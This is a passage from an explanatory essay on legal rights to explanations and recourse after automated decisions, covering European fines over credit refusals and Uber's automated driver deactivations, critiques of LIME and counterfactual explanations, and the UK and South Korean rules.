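Two German authorities have fined companies that did not explain why they refused someone credit. In 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good SCHUFA credit score and a regular high income. When the customer asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms but would not say why it considered this customer a poor risk. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit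 and had not properly answered when they asked why.

Both authorities objected that the companies had not given specific reasons. The companies could have met that objection by naming a factor the customers could not change.

In a case about drivers' work, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a far larger fine on Uber in August 2026, €824,990,000, for breaching Article 22 and the duty to inform people about how it uses their data, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that this is the second-largest penalty ever issued under European privacy law.

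The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that Uber had deactivated drivers "without warning" and that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

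This case is closer to recourse than the German ones. Drivers cannot set their own ratings, but they can often improve them, for example by keeping the car cleaner. A driver who received a warning and learned what rating Uber required would have had a chance to keep working. Human review would help a different group, such as honest drivers whom the software wrongly suspected of fraud, who would have had nothing to improve.

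In October 2026, the Italian data protection authority decided a case about a refused loan that concerned data sharing rather than the right to an explanation. An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, had applied to Deutsche Bank through an online portal. According to Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026), she complained that the bank had entered details of her income and existing debts on a platform shared with Poste, where staff who handled loans could see them. The authority fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000 because their privacy notices should have named each company as a recipient of her data.

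The authority did not find that software had made the decision, and it did not assess the reasons the applicant received. But the case shows why applicants may not know which company refused them, and could send a request for an explanation to the wrong one. According to the bank, they hear only the final result, through Poste, and see nothing of the credit analysis. With an accurate privacy notice, they can at least find out whom to ask.

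### Whether standard explanation methods are good enough

Many organisations will use explanation software to meet these duties, but some researchers doubt that this will give people what the law promises. According to the blog SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect explanation methods with the law fails to do so. The blog also reports that Górski goes further and calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

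The review criticizes research, so it does not show that the explanations people actually receive are unlawful. Górski's charge is more serious, and the Austrian case gives it some support. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was a technical description that CK could not have used to understand or contest the refusal. But the courts found the statement inadequate, so the case is better evidence that companies will try to give poor explanations than that the law permits them.

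The Court's wording is a particular problem for LIME, which explains a complex model through a simpler one. A company has to describe the procedure it actually applied, which used the complex model. If the two models disagree about the applicant, the explanation could name a factor that played no part in the refusal.

Counterfactual explanations avoid this problem because the lender can change the data, run the real model again and check the result. But the Court did not specify which of the many true counterfactuals a company should give, so it could choose one that suits it.

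Freiesleben, Meding and König also argued that an ordinary counterfactual is weak evidence that a decision was wrong. This matters more for the GDPR right, which exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, than for recourse.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but has since relaxed the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that organisations may now generally leave significant decisions to software if they provide safeguards, though decisions based on special categories of data remain restricted.

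Under the safeguards, an organisation must inform people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An EU lender must offer much the same protections when it relies on a contract or on consent. The main difference is that an EU lender must first show that one of the three exceptions applies, for instance that automation is necessary for the contract, while a British lender usually does not have to.

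Ana would notice little change. She could ask a human to reconsider her application in either place, but neither Article 22 nor its replacement would require the lender to give her a way to get it approved.

### South Korea

South Korea's Credit Information Use and Protection Act comes closer to providing a right to recourse. Under Article 36-2, added in 2020, people can ask a credit-scoring company or lender whether it assessed them automatically, what the result was, and which main criteria and data it used. They can also submit information they think will improve the result. If the data were inaccurate or out of date, people can have the data corrected or deleted and ask the company to recalculate the result. The company can refuse in some circumstances, including when compliance would make it difficult to enter into or continue the transaction.

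The right to a new calculation would help Ben. Suppose he pays his card down to 29% of the limit, but the lender's file still shows 70%. Because his data are out of date, he could ask for a new result without waiting for the next routine update, and he would have 100 points. The right would help him have the change counted once he had made it, but he would not learn from it beforehand that 30% was the figure to aim for.

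The right to submit favourable information is less certain to help. Ana could send in two years of rent receipts, but she is entitled to a new calculation only if the existing data is wrong or out of date. If the scorecard gives no points for rent, her score would stay the same.

She also could not ask for a new calculation on the basis of her age, because the lender has recorded it correctly. If the lender still listed her as 24 after her 25th birthday, she could have the record updated and her score recalculated. She would then pass if she had also paid down her card.
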